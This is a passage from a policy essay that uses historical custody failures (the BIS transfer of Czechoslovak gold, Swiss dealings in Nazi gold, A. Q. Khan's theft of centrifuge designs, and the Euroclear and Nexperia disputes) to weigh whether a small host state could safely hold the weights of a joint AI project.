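Members of Parliament did not know that the Bank of England had completed the transfer in March, and much of their debate on 5 June was about how to prevent it. On 26 May Simon had asked Montagu Norman, the Bank's governor, whether it still held the gold. Norman did not say, and replied that the Bank could not tell which gold belonged to the BIS and which to the BIS's customers. Simon repeated this to the Commons in the June debate. When the former prime minister David Lloyd George asked where the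 £6 million was, Simon said that nobody could answer, according to Hansard.

### Who could have stopped it

The president of the BIS could have held the order until the next board meeting. The governor of the Bank of France suggested asking him to do so, and also wanted the British and French treasuries to protest. Norman told his colleagues on 22 March that he had refused. He considered it "wrong and dangerous" for the BIS's future to put political pressure on its president. By then most of the gold was in the German account, but some was probably still in London.

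The Bank of England may also have had a veto. Under article 19 of the BIS statutes, which the founders drafted at Baden-Baden, a central bank must have the chance to object before the BIS carries out a financial operation in its market. Moving gold from one account to another may not count as such an operation, but Norman did not test whether it did. He was a director of the BIS, and another Bank of England director, Sir Otto Niemeyer, chaired its board.

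The British government believed it was powerless to stop the transfer. Its lawyers advised that the agreements of 1930 and 1936 barred it from doing so "by way of legislation or otherwise". Harold Macmillan, then a backbench MP, asked twice whether Britain could take the matter to the tribunal. Simon replied that, as far as he knew, nobody disputed that the BIS had acted lawfully. Even a sympathetic tribunal would have been far too slow to stop a transfer that took one day.

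A smaller case on 1 June shows how little time there was to resolve doubts. The BIS ordered sales and shipments of £860,000 of gold that the Reichsbank had sent to London. This time the Bank of England consulted Simon, who wanted to hear from his lawyers first. When the BIS complained that the delay would disrupt payments due the next day, the Bank of England went ahead without waiting for the lawyers' advice.

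The Swiss government had no part in approving the transfer. It could not have stepped in to save the depositor's gold without breaking the treaty promise that had persuaded the founders to come to Basel.

Czechoslovakia would probably have done better to keep the gold in London under its own name. A 1939 act of Parliament restricted Czechoslovak accounts in Britain, and by June the government had identified £14–15 million in assets that it covered. The act did not cover gold held for the BIS, which had immunity intended to prevent governments from taking deposits. That immunity also prevented the British government, which was friendly to Czechoslovakia, from protecting the gold.

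That reading of the treaties lasted only until September, when Britain went to war and its government ordered the Bank of England not to carry out any BIS instruction that seemed likely to help the enemy. Norman objected that this was "quite at variance" with how everyone had understood the immunities, which applied in war as well as in peace. In October Britain agreed in principle to have Norman and Niemeyer ask the BIS to refuse further transfers of Czechoslovak gold to Germany, if the French directors did the same, which was close to what Norman had rejected in March. The members of an AI project should likewise expect that a government will respect an inconvenient immunity while the cost is a few million pounds, but might drop it when its own survival is at stake.

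### Orders given under duress

The Prague order passed the usual fraud check because it had two genuine signatures. Requiring a second signature protects a bank against one dishonest employee, but both signatories were in a city full of German soldiers. A joint AI project would need approvals from people in different countries, so that no single army could reach all of them. Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders would meet this requirement.

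The treaty could also suspend a member's instructions as soon as a foreign army occupied its territory, and keep them suspended until the other members confirmed that its officials were acting freely. The same rule would have to apply to the host. The BIS prepared for an invasion of Switzerland, and from May to October 1940 it worked from a hotel in Château-d'Oex, away from the border.

Norman would have disliked such a rule. If members can freeze a partner's property whenever they doubt its independence, they may do so in an ordinary political quarrel, and fewer governments will trust the institution. This is a real problem for a bank, whose customers expect to be paid on time, but a much smaller one for a store of model weights. A freeze might make a member wait three weeks for a copy, but nobody can recall a copy released by mistake.

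Open coercion is easier to deal with than private threats. If a patron threatened a host's government in private, there would be no visible use of force, and the other members might have no grounds for suspending anything. The transfer of Czechoslovak gold after the Munich agreement of 1938 falls between these cases. Germany had taken the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, and claimed the gold that backed the banknotes circulating there. Michálek reports that the Swiss National Bank held 11,218 kilograms of this gold and the BIS about 2,066 kilograms in Bern and Brussels, all of which went to the Reichsbank. Czechoslovakia still had its own government when Germany took the region, but it argued after the war that the Munich agreement was sufficient proof of pressure.

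### Switzerland buys gold from Germany

During the Second World War, Switzerland began buying gold as well as storing it. Germany's trading partners increasingly refused its currency, so it needed gold to buy foreign money and war materials. *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, a 1997 US government report, estimates that Germany took $579 million in gold from the central banks of occupied Europe. Gold worth about $400 million went to the Swiss National Bank, partly for its own account and partly for those of other countries.

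In the 1990s the Swiss government appointed a commission of historians, led by Jean-François Bergier, to examine these dealings. It found that the Swiss National Bank had bought gold worth 1.2 billion Swiss francs (about $280 million at the time) from the Reichsbank. According to a Reuters report on the findings in the Los Angeles Times (1998), the Swiss bank's managers knew they were buying stolen gold. The purchases included about 120 kilograms that the SS had taken from concentration camp victims. The Jewish news agency JTA reported that the Swiss bank made no effort to avoid such gold and has defended the trade as necessary for Switzerland's economic stability.

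Much of the gold was Belgian. JTA's *Swiss National Bank Admits It Helped Nazi War Machine During WWII* describes how it travelled from Dakar, in French West Africa, to occupied France and on to Berlin. There the Germans melted it down and recast it with a pre-war date. The BIS received some stolen gold too. It had invested in German bonds in 1930 and 1931, and the Reichsbank paid most of the interest in gold, including 3.7 tonnes that came from the Belgian and Dutch central banks. The BIS received this gold after promising in December 1939 to avoid business that helped one side in the war against the other.

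In these purchases, Germany already had the gold, and Switzerland made it usable by exchanging it for a currency that other countries would accept. This differs from the earlier model, in which a host sells a partner's property. Similarly, a government with stolen AI model weights but too few chips might rent computing power from companies in a neutral country, and those companies could say that they did not know which model their customer was running.

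### The warning and the settlement

On 5 January 1943 the Allies warned neutral countries that they might treat transfers of property from occupied territory as invalid, even if the transfers looked legal and voluntary. The Prague order was such a transfer. A second declaration, in February 1944, dealt specifically with gold. Together the declarations amounted to a no-purchase pledge, but the neutral countries had never signed it, and Swiss purchases continued until the end of the war.

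Switzerland had strong reasons to ignore the warning at first. After the fall of France in 1940, it was surrounded by the Axis powers and territory they controlled, and the Allies could only threaten to punish it after a victory that was not yet certain. In the model's terms, Germany's threat (T) was large and immediate, while the Allies' penalty (C) was distant and uncertain.

The Allies and Switzerland negotiated in Washington in 1946. The Allies thought Switzerland had accepted between $185 million and $289 million of looted gold. According to the Swiss Embassy, they decided to ask for $130 million, although the Florida Center for Instructional Technology's *Postwar Allied-Swiss Negotiations* gives the American opening figure as $200 million. Alfred Hirs of the Swiss National Bank conceded at an internal meeting that his bank had apparently taken 551 million francs' worth of Belgian gold.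 He insisted that it had acted in good faith, a claim that the Bergier commission's later findings make hard to believe.

Switzerland finally agreed to pay 250 million francs, or $58.1 million, in gold. The United States accepted this as two-thirds of the $88 million in looted Belgian gold that the Swiss admitted to having. The payment equalled 45 per cent of the amount Hirs had conceded in private, and 21 per cent of all the gold the Swiss National Bank had bought from the Reichsbank. In return, the Allies gave up all further claims to the gold.

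These percentages do not show whether the trade benefited Switzerland overall. The Swiss National Bank had given Germany francs for the gold, so its profit was much less than 1.2 billion francs, and the settlement may have exceeded that profit. But Switzerland had also gained supplies and perhaps some safety from a neighbour that could have invaded, so a government in the same position might well make the same choice.

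The second half of the agreement was harder to enforce. Switzerland was to sell German property on its territory, which American estimates valued at between $250 million and $750 million, and share the proceeds equally with the Allies. The Swiss delayed, and repeatedly told American diplomats that they feared retaliation by a future German government, according to *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*. They also worried about Switzerland's reputation among bankers as a refuge. Switzerland's reputation for protecting foreigners' property gave it a reason to protect German property, whereas the case for a small host assumes that its reputation will make it loyal to the members it serves.

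Stuart Eizenstat, the American official in charge of the 1997 report, thought the United States and its allies had not pressed the neutral countries hard enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Report Castigates Role of Swiss in Financing Nazis*. When the Bergier commission published its findings on gold the following year, the Swiss government refused to reopen the settlement, according to JTA's *News Analysis*.

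The BIS faced even lighter consequences. In July 1944 the Allied conference at Bretton Woods called for its abolition "at the earliest possible moment". European central bankers wanted to keep it, and by early 1948 the other governments had dropped the idea. An institution that many governments find useful can survive serious misconduct, so a threat to replace a careless custodian of model weights would be less credible.

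### Getting the gold back

The BIS returned the 3.7 tonnes of Belgian and Dutch gold in 1948, after captured German records revealed its origin. The United States, Britain and France put recovered gold into a common pool and set up a commission to divide it among the countries that Germany had robbed. Because the Germans had melted down so many bars, the commission gave each country a share in proportion to its loss, whether or not anyone could identify its original gold.

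Czechoslovakia applied in April 1947 and spent years answering requests for account books, translated letters and evidence that its officials had acted under pressure. The commission eventually recognised its claim, but the United States blocked delivery. Prague did not receive its share of the gold until 1982, more than four decades after the order to the BIS.

This remedy was slow, but it worked because only one party can hold an ingot at a time. Every bar that entered a German account had left another account, so the books showed how much was missing and when it had gone. A country repaid with the same amount of other gold was as rich as before, and the thief no longer had the gold. Copying a model's weights would leave no such gap in the accounts. Even if the members recovered every copy, a government that had used one for a year would keep whatever it had learned or built in that time.

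## Centrifuge designs copied from the Netherlands

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had pooled their work on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, in a joint project on Dutch soil. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied the technology and took it home. The partners still had all their drawings and machines. Because the Netherlands belonged to NATO, the case is evidence about small host states but not about neutral ones.

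### The Treaty of Almelo

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. Molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant passes it through thousands of them to make reactor fuel or bomb material.

The three governments signed their treaty at Almelo, a Dutch town near the German border, on 4 March 1970. The treaty, whose text appears in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), entitled each country to an equal stake in joint companies that would build and run enrichment plants. It barred all three from using centrifuges commercially on their own. The governments also promised to follow common security rules and not to help any state without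 nuclear weapons acquire them.

A Joint Committee supervised the work. Each government had one vote, and the committee had to agree unanimously to approve the site of a major plant or let information leave the three countries. This kept any two governments from making such decisions without the third, but it also let the host veto any order directed at itself. Partners who distrusted the host's security could do little except complain, because a dispute could go to arbitration only if no party objected on security grounds, and no government could give notice of withdrawal until July 1981.

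Each country worked through its own organisation. According to the campaign group WISE International, these were Uranit in West Germany, Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN) in the Netherlands and, at first, the Atomic Energy Authority in Britain, which also ran the British military programme. The Dutch and German pilot plant was sited at Almelo in the Netherlands, so West Germany relied on Dutch security for part of its work. The joint company, Urenco, was a commercial success. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco’s Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, put its share of the world market for enrichment services at nearly 30 per cent, with European plants at Almelo, Capenhurst in England and Gronau in Germany.

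### Khan's job and Veerman's warnings

Khan had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did centrifuge research for UCN. Within a week he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo to learn how the centrifuges worked, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, became suspicious of Khan. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an inquiry into whether the state had harmed Veerman, compares his account with the surviving files. Veerman said Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice called FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan.

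The Dutch government had its own reason to look more closely at Khan, because a security official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had him taken off centrifuge work in 1975. Justice minister Piet Hein Donner told the lower house of the Dutch parliament in January 2006 that a limited investigation at the time had found no grounds for further action. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975.

Veerman gave a full account only after Khan had left. In September 1976 he described his suspicions to the parent company's directors, with an officer of the BVD, the Dutch domestic intelligence service, present. In mid-1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of state secrets. He later told the BVD that a director had wanted the letter and had said it would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it, so it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it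 over. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later judged it plausible that his dismissal was connected with his warnings.

Veerman's accounts vary. He told the police in 1980 that he had alerted his superiors while Khan was still at FDO, but the government's inquiry dated his first clear warning to September 1976. Even if the later date is right, the BVD had heard his suspicions about three years before the criminal investigation began, and it did not interview him again until July 1979. FDO also had commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. The released files listed in Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB* include a summary of FDO's deals with Pakistan, and FDO's former lawyer remembered an investigation into parts the company had sent there at Khan's request.

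Britain and West Germany learned of the affair late. In December 1979 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had not told their partners "for four long years" (Hansard, 1979). Margaret Thatcher replied the next month that a confidential Dutch report had examined how far Dutch officials understood the significance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). The Joint Committee had already agreed in June 1979 to review security procedures.

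The Netherlands kept its plant and its third of Urenco. In the earlier model, members punish the host if they discover a covert copy, but Urenco's other members imposed almost no penalty. They had less reason to punish the Dutch for negligence than for a deliberate sale. A host that wanted to sell could exploit this by making its complicity look like the carelessness at FDO.

### The inquiry and the trial

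A group of officials known as the Bos working group finished the Dutch report in October 1979. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes the report's published conclusions. The group could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on, but it considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and had saved considerable time in building a pilot plant.

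Officials reported in July 1979 that Khan had got hold of parts of the 4M, a much more advanced centrifuge, but the public version that parliament received in 1980 left this out. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005) revealed the omission, and in December 2005 the government released the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) with names removed.

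It is still unclear exactly what Khan took. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economics minister, told parliament in 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, but had learned who Urenco's suppliers were. The MP Farah Karimi objected that the IAEA had found blueprints in Iran that were supposedly the same as Khan's. Brinkhorst also argued that nobody had regarded centrifuges as a proliferation threat until the early 1970s. This is a poor excuse for what happened at FDO, because Khan started there two years after the three governments had signed a treaty with rules on secrecy and nuclear weapons.

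An Amsterdam court convicted Khan in his absence on 14 November 1983. An appeals court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had sent the summons to an address where he was not living. The prosecutors decided not to try him again, since Pakistan would not extradite him. Another MP, Krista van Velzen, pointed out in 2006 that Khan had since returned to the Netherlands several times, sometimes with permission. The criminal file had disappeared by then. The national archives inspectorate thought the court had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, but could not rule out that somebody had borrowed and never returned it.

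Dutch criminal law had a gap, as Austria's did for spying on international organisations. Karimi asked why a businessman named Slebos, who had said on television that he had helped Pakistan get the bomb, was charged only under economic law. Donner answered that Dutch law did not make such help a separate offence. The court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and fined him €100,000, and prosecutors appealed.

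### Lubbers and the CIA

Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave another explanation on VPRO radio in August 2005. He said the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. Rediff (2005) reported that Lubbers described requests in 1975 and 1986, and said the BVD had also asked his ministry not to act.

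Lubbers was well placed to know, and he was not the first to make the claim. The New York Times reported in December 2004 that the CIA had twice kept the Dutch from arresting Khan, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. But the two accounts may share a source, and Lubbers was remembering events from up to thirty years earlier. One MP in the 2006 debate cited press reports of a different version, in which Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and so assumed he did not need to prosecute. Donner had told parliament that he knew of no source for American involvement. The US State Department declined to discuss "events long in the past", according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

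A diplomatic cable published by the National Security Archive shows other American officials asking the Dutch to use their knowledge of centrifuges to help stop Pakistan's purchases. Lubbers's claim is still plausible, because an intelligence service could have wanted to watch Khan while diplomats tried to block his orders, but no document or second witness confirms it.

If Lubbers was right, the Netherlands tolerated the leak to please an ally that was not a customer. Britain and West Germany would have lost control of their technology through a private arrangement between the Dutch and a country outside the project. The same could happen to an AI project if a friendly intelligence service chose to watch a thief rather than stop him, and only the host state knew.

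### The exchange with China

Khan's own writings are the main source for this account of what followed. In September 1976, nine months after leaving the Netherlands, he joined Pakistan's delegation to Mao Zedong's funeral in Beijing. According to Rediff (2009), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, he briefed three senior Chinese weapons officials there on how European-designed centrifuges could help China's lagging enrichment programme. Pakistan was therefore offering the technology long before it had made weapons-grade uranium itself.

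In a letter to his wife, published in Fox News' *A letter written by A Q Khan to his wife*, Khan described 15 years of cooperation with China. He wrote that Pakistan built a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong in central China and sent 135 planeloads of equipment, and that China supplied drawings of a nuclear weapon, 50 kilograms of enriched uranium and 15 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) describes the enriched uranium as highly enriched. If it was weapons-grade, it was nearly enough for two bombs by the IAEA's yardstick.

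Khan is not a reliable witness. He gave his account after his government had put pressure on him, and he had an interest in showing that the state had approved his dealings. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan* argues that he probably played down his part in supplying Iran. The claim that China helped Pakistan has better support. Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* reports that American officials said they had known of the transfer for decades and had once confronted the Chinese, who denied it. It also says that Khan's network passed related Chinese design information to Libya, which it could hardly have done unless Pakistan had received some. There is less evidence that Pakistan gave China centrifuges in return, and most of it comes from Khan.

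If the exchange took place as he described, it is the closest historical parallel to a small host selling model weights to a patron. Pakistan, a weak state, would have given copied designs to a great power that could use them, in return for something Pakistan badly wanted. Pakistan would have lost nothing in the exchange, since it kept the designs and used them in its own programme.

In the earlier model, a patron that already has the weights can refuse to pay. Pakistan avoided this problem because China needed its teams to help install the centrifuges and get them working. A buyer of weights would need much less help once it had the file, so a sensible host would demand payment in advance, perhaps in chips or weapons, which the patron could not easily take back.

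### Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan confessed in 2004 to selling nuclear secrets to Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to VPRO. The evidence about Iran is good. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the IAEA found that his network supplied centrifuge designs and a few machines at and after a 1987 meeting in Dubai. VPRO also reported that the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya used the advanced Dutch technology that the public version of the 1979 report left out.

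The details of the North Korean trade are harder to establish, partly because journalists have relied on papers from Khan. 38 North's *How A.Q. Khan Helped Distort America’s DPRK Policy* (2010) criticises newspaper stories based on one of his letters. Arms Control Wonk (2011) describes a later dispute over a memo that a senior North Korean official supposedly sent Khan.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had no agreement with any of these buyers and no way to recover the designs. A joint AI project would face the same difficulty if someone stole its weights and sold them. The members might choose a host with no links to their main rival and still lose the weights to that rival through a third country.

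### Plants that the operator cannot copy

The partners later restricted who could learn how the centrifuges worked. Under the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff with France, they moved this knowledge from Urenco to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco owns jointly with the French company now called Orano. ETC makes the centrifuges, and its two owners run their plants as the same kind of "black box" that Germany proposed in 2007. Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, works this way.

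The treaty text in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007) requires a national agency that reasonably suspects a leak to promptly tell the other governments, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent another. This rule would have helped in the 1970s, when it would have required the Dutch to warn Britain and West Germany by September 1976 at the latest. Exporting countries also tightened their rules for new customers. Under the guidelines reprinted by EDAM (2012), suppliers should not send enrichment technology to a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan has never joined.

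A black-box arrangement still requires some disclosure. Hibbs and Rengifo describe "gray" areas in which ETC has shared classified information with American nuclear regulators, who had to check that the New Mexico plant was safe, and with the people who assemble the centrifuges. An AI data centre would need similar exceptions for safety inspectors, which would carry the same risk of abuse as the emergency access in Kazakhstan's host agreement.

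Under a black-box arrangement, the host of an AI project would supply land, electricity and guards but receive only the model's answers. Belfield suggests two ways to share a jointly trained model. Users could send it questions over a network, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in a participating state, and that organisation would serve users itself. Only the network option fits the black-box principle, because a transfer would create a copy of the model in another country.

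A black box at Almelo would not have stopped Khan, though. He worked for a laboratory that was developing centrifuges, and people who improve a machine have to know how it works. AI researchers may also need direct access to weights for some experiments. A small state would therefore be a safer place to run a finished model on sealed machines than to develop the next one, unless researchers could work without being able to remove the weights.

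### Britain's request to Urenco

Black boxes do not stop the technology's owners from using it for military purposes. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help re-establish a nuclear fuel cycle for defence. British submarine reactors use weapons-grade uranium (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, 2026). The Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint companies from making such uranium for bombs, but not for submarine fuel. It also does not stop Britain from building a separate military plant with the shared technology.

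The other governments could still refuse to provide centrifuges by instructing their representatives in ETC to vote against the supply. The Dutch government instead told parliament that Urenco was obliged to cooperate, because Britain had reserved this possibility when the company began. Germany had made no public statement by July.

Comparing the two hosts supports the first premise of the case for a small host. Britain has nuclear submarines and wants to use the technology for them, while the Netherlands had no such programme. But the centrifuge designs reached Pakistan through the Netherlands, so having no military use for the technology did not make the Dutch good at protecting it. The members of an AI project would also have to specify in the treaty whether one of them could later use the shared model for military purposes, since vague wording would favour the member with the strongest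 army.

### How soon a thief could use the copy

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Khan said that Pakistan reached 90 per cent enrichment by early 1983, about seven years after he left the Netherlands. Pakistan first had to buy or make thousands of precision parts. *The Khan Affair* (1980), by the US Embassy in The Hague, mentions 6,500 specially hardened tubes exported from the Netherlands. Other governments had years to try to stop these purchases, although they failed.

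They would have much less time if model weights were stolen. A buyer with suitable chips could run the model almost at once, and the thief would not need Khan's training to copy it. Veerman gave his full warning nine months after Khan had left. Chinese developers might be up to nine months behind the best American model, by the upper estimate given earlier, so a warning that late could come after the buyer had gained most of the benefit.

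*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares chips and data centres with uranium and enrichment plants, because both need large investments and can serve peaceful or harmful purposes. By that analogy, a centrifuge design is more like a method for training a model, and the model's weights are more like the enriched uranium. But weights can be copied as easily as a drawing, so someone who steals them gets a finished product.

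A shortage of chips would delay some countries that stole the weights. A poor country with few chips would have to buy them abroad, as Pakistan did with centrifuge parts, and chip-producing countries could try to block its orders. A great power with its own data centres would not face this delay.

Model weights lose their value faster than centrifuge designs. Khan's network was still selling 1970s technology in 1987, and inspectors found machines based on it in Libya in 2004. A model only two years old might interest few buyers. A host that wanted a steady income from stolen weights would have to copy each new version, and each copy would give the members another chance to catch the host.

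## Belgium and the Netherlands under pressure over foreign assets

A small state may also face open demands from stronger governments to take control of foreign property in its territory. Belgium resisted such a demand over Russia's central-bank reserves. The Netherlands took control of a Chinese-owned chipmaker after American officials complained about its chief executive, although the Dutch minister responsible denies acting for the United States.

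Both countries belong to NATO and the European Union, so neither case shows how a neutral government would behave. A neutral host might have to bear its losses alone, but fewer partners would be able to put pressure on it. The property in both cases belonged to outsiders, so neither government had to betray the members of a joint project.

### Russia's reserves in Brussels

Euroclear, a company based in Brussels, holds securities and settles trades for banks, central banks and other investors. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned transactions involving the Russian central bank's reserves. Euroclear now holds €204 billion in frozen assets belonging to the central bank and other Russian owners, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues, costing Euroclear hundreds of millions* (2026). Valérie Urbain, Euroclear's chief executive, said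 the company owed the central bank about €185 billion, in an interview that the Russian newspaper Vedomosti summarised in November 2026.

Euroclear normally holds securities as a custodian, so they remain the client's property and do not appear on its balance sheet. Russia held mostly short-term bonds, which matured into cash that Euroclear could not send to Moscow because of the freeze. That cash went onto Euroclear's balance sheet, along with an obligation to repay it one day. By September 2026 Russian assets made up about 84 per cent of Euroclear's €244 billion balance sheet, according to Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026).

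Euroclear invests this cash, and the EU takes most of the profit to support Ukraine. The payments had reached about €8 billion by August 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed borrowing the cash itself from Euroclear and other institutions and lending it to Ukraine, which would repay the loan only after Russia had paid reparations. About €210 billion in Russian assets would have backed the loan, according to the Kyiv Post's *EU Council Ends Uncertainty With €90B Loan Decision for Ukraine*. The Commission could argue that this was not confiscation, because Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear.

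A draft American peace plan that leaked in November 2025 would have put $100 billion of the frozen assets into US-led reconstruction in Ukraine and given the United States half the profits. Belgium's European partners and its most powerful ally therefore wanted to use the assets it held in different ways.

### Why Belgium feared the loan more than its partners did

Under the Commission's plan, Euroclear would have swapped its cash for the EU's promise to repay. If a court or a peace settlement had then required it to return the reserves, it would have owed Moscow money it no longer had. Euroclear's CEO, Urbain, said the company's own capital could not absorb such a loss. According to Sputnik Türkiye's *Euroclear CEO'su Urbain'den ‘Rus varlıkları’ uyarısı* (2026), she said the shareholders would have to step in first and, because the Belgian state is one of them, taxpayers would be the last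 resort. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in repeating this warning, but the risk to Belgium as a part-owner is real.

A debt of €185 billion is more than a quarter of what Belgium's economy produces in a year, but only about 1 per cent of what the whole EU produces. Belgium's government therefore set three conditions, each of which dealt with a different danger:

- The other governments had to share liability for lawsuits and other legal claims.
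- They had to guarantee the money in case the EU did not repay Euroclear.
- They had to provide cash quickly if Euroclear had to pay Russia, since a guarantee that took months to collect would not save a company with a bill due that week.

No guarantee could fully cover the loss of customers' trust. Urbain said the debate had already made international investors doubt whether the EU would respect the rule of law. She had an interest in protecting her company, but the concern is plausible because other central banks could move their reserves out of Brussels. If they did, the loss of business would fall on Belgium and not on its partners, which never had that business.

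Belgium resisted its closest partners to protect a hostile state's property. This is better evidence for the third premise, that a host profits from being trusted, than anything in the history of CERN or the Kazakh fuel bank. But Belgium also named the terms on which it might agree, so the risk to its reputation discouraged a seizure without ruling one out.

### The December decision and the Russian lawsuits

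EU leaders shelved the plan at their summit of 18–19 December 2025. According to the European Council's conclusions (2025), they agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion from the EU's own borrowing, at no cost to the Czech Republic, Hungary or Slovakia. The Russian assets would stay frozen, and the EU reserved the right to use them to repay the loan. The leaders also asked for more work on a loan backed by the assets. IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025) attributes the plan's failure mainly to Belgian resistance. According to Reuters' *Ukraine welcomes EUR90bn EU loan despite lack of deal on Russian assets* (2025), Vladimir Putin said the EU had backed away because it feared serious repercussions. Both explanations could be right, since Belgium would have suffered many of those repercussions.

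Earlier that month, the EU had made the freeze indefinite. Until then, its governments had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months, so a single veto could have forced Euroclear to start repaying Russia.

Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow in December 2025, while the EU was still debating the loan. It also threatened to sue in foreign and international courts and enforce their rulings around the world, according to the Greek news site Real.gr. In May 2026 the Moscow court awarded the central bank 18.2 trillion roubles. Euroclear's lawyers said the company had not had a fair trial, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported. Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026) values the award at about €200.1 billion and reports that a higher court rejected Euroclear's further appeal on 22 October.

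The EU gave Euroclear some legal protection in July 2026, when European courts became able to forbid claimants to enforce Russian judgments outside the EU. Russia's central bank responded by asking a Brussels court to seize documents at Euroclear's headquarters, according to the Belgian newspaper L'Echo. In a separate case, Belgium's highest administrative court annulled the government's refusal to release assets to an investor, ruling that the finance minister had improperly delegated such decisions to the Treasury. Vedomosti reported the ruling, citing a Russian law firm that handles these claims.

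Euroclear put the direct costs of sanctions and Russian countermeasures at €233 million for the first nine months of 2026. The frozen assets earned €3.6 billion in the same period, more than fifteen times as much. That income can easily cover the cost of defending the assets in court, but it could not cover a €200 billion judgment if Russia managed to enforce one abroad.

The reserves were still frozen and unspent in mid-November 2026. Senior EU officials had told the Kyiv Independent in October that using them ranked last among the options for financing Ukraine. Two prominent Ukrainians had just suggested moving the reserves to another European custodian. Urbain replied that moving them without also moving Euroclear's debt to Russia would bankrupt Euroclear.

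### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in 2019. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economics minister, took partial control of Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act of 1952. The act, which no minister had used before, lets ministers give orders to the owners of goods to keep those goods available in an emergency. The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Karremans could block or reverse the company's decisions, but ownership did not change and production could continue.

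*Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025) gave parliament an official timeline. On 18 September the ministry received the first reports that Nexperia was improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign company that Zhang controlled. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink its European sites. On 25 September Karremans decided in principle to intervene. He later told parliament that he had seen very convincing evidence but could not publish it without endangering national security and possibly his sources.

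On 1 October, some of Nexperia's directors separately asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run, to investigate. The court suspended Zhang the next day and soon placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The judges found that Zhang had ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million worth of silicon wafers from another of his companies, although Nexperia needed only about a third of that amount, according to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

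### Did the Netherlands act for Washington?

The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in December 2024. The Amsterdam court's ruling quotes the minutes of a meeting about Nexperia between American officials and the Dutch foreign ministry on 12 June 2025. In KION's fuller quotation of the minutes, the Americans said it was "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" for the company to qualify for an exemption from the list. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The Dutch order followed the next day.

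China claimed that the Netherlands had acted under American pressure. Karremans told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that he had issued the order without being instructed by any country or consulting one. The record of the 4 December debate on the case, *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*, shows that many members were unconvinced. Laurens Dassen said that, after reading the court's ruling, he could hardly imagine that the United States had not been actively involved. Another member asked why the minister had left the American blacklist out of his speech on the background. Karremans replied that the new American rule had played no part in his decision.

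Karremans decided to intervene four days before Washington issued its rule, which helps his case. But Dutch officials had known since June what the Americans wanted, and his ministry had warned Nexperia that month about the coming restrictions. The minutes do not prove China's claim, because they set out a condition for an exemption but contain no request to take over the company.

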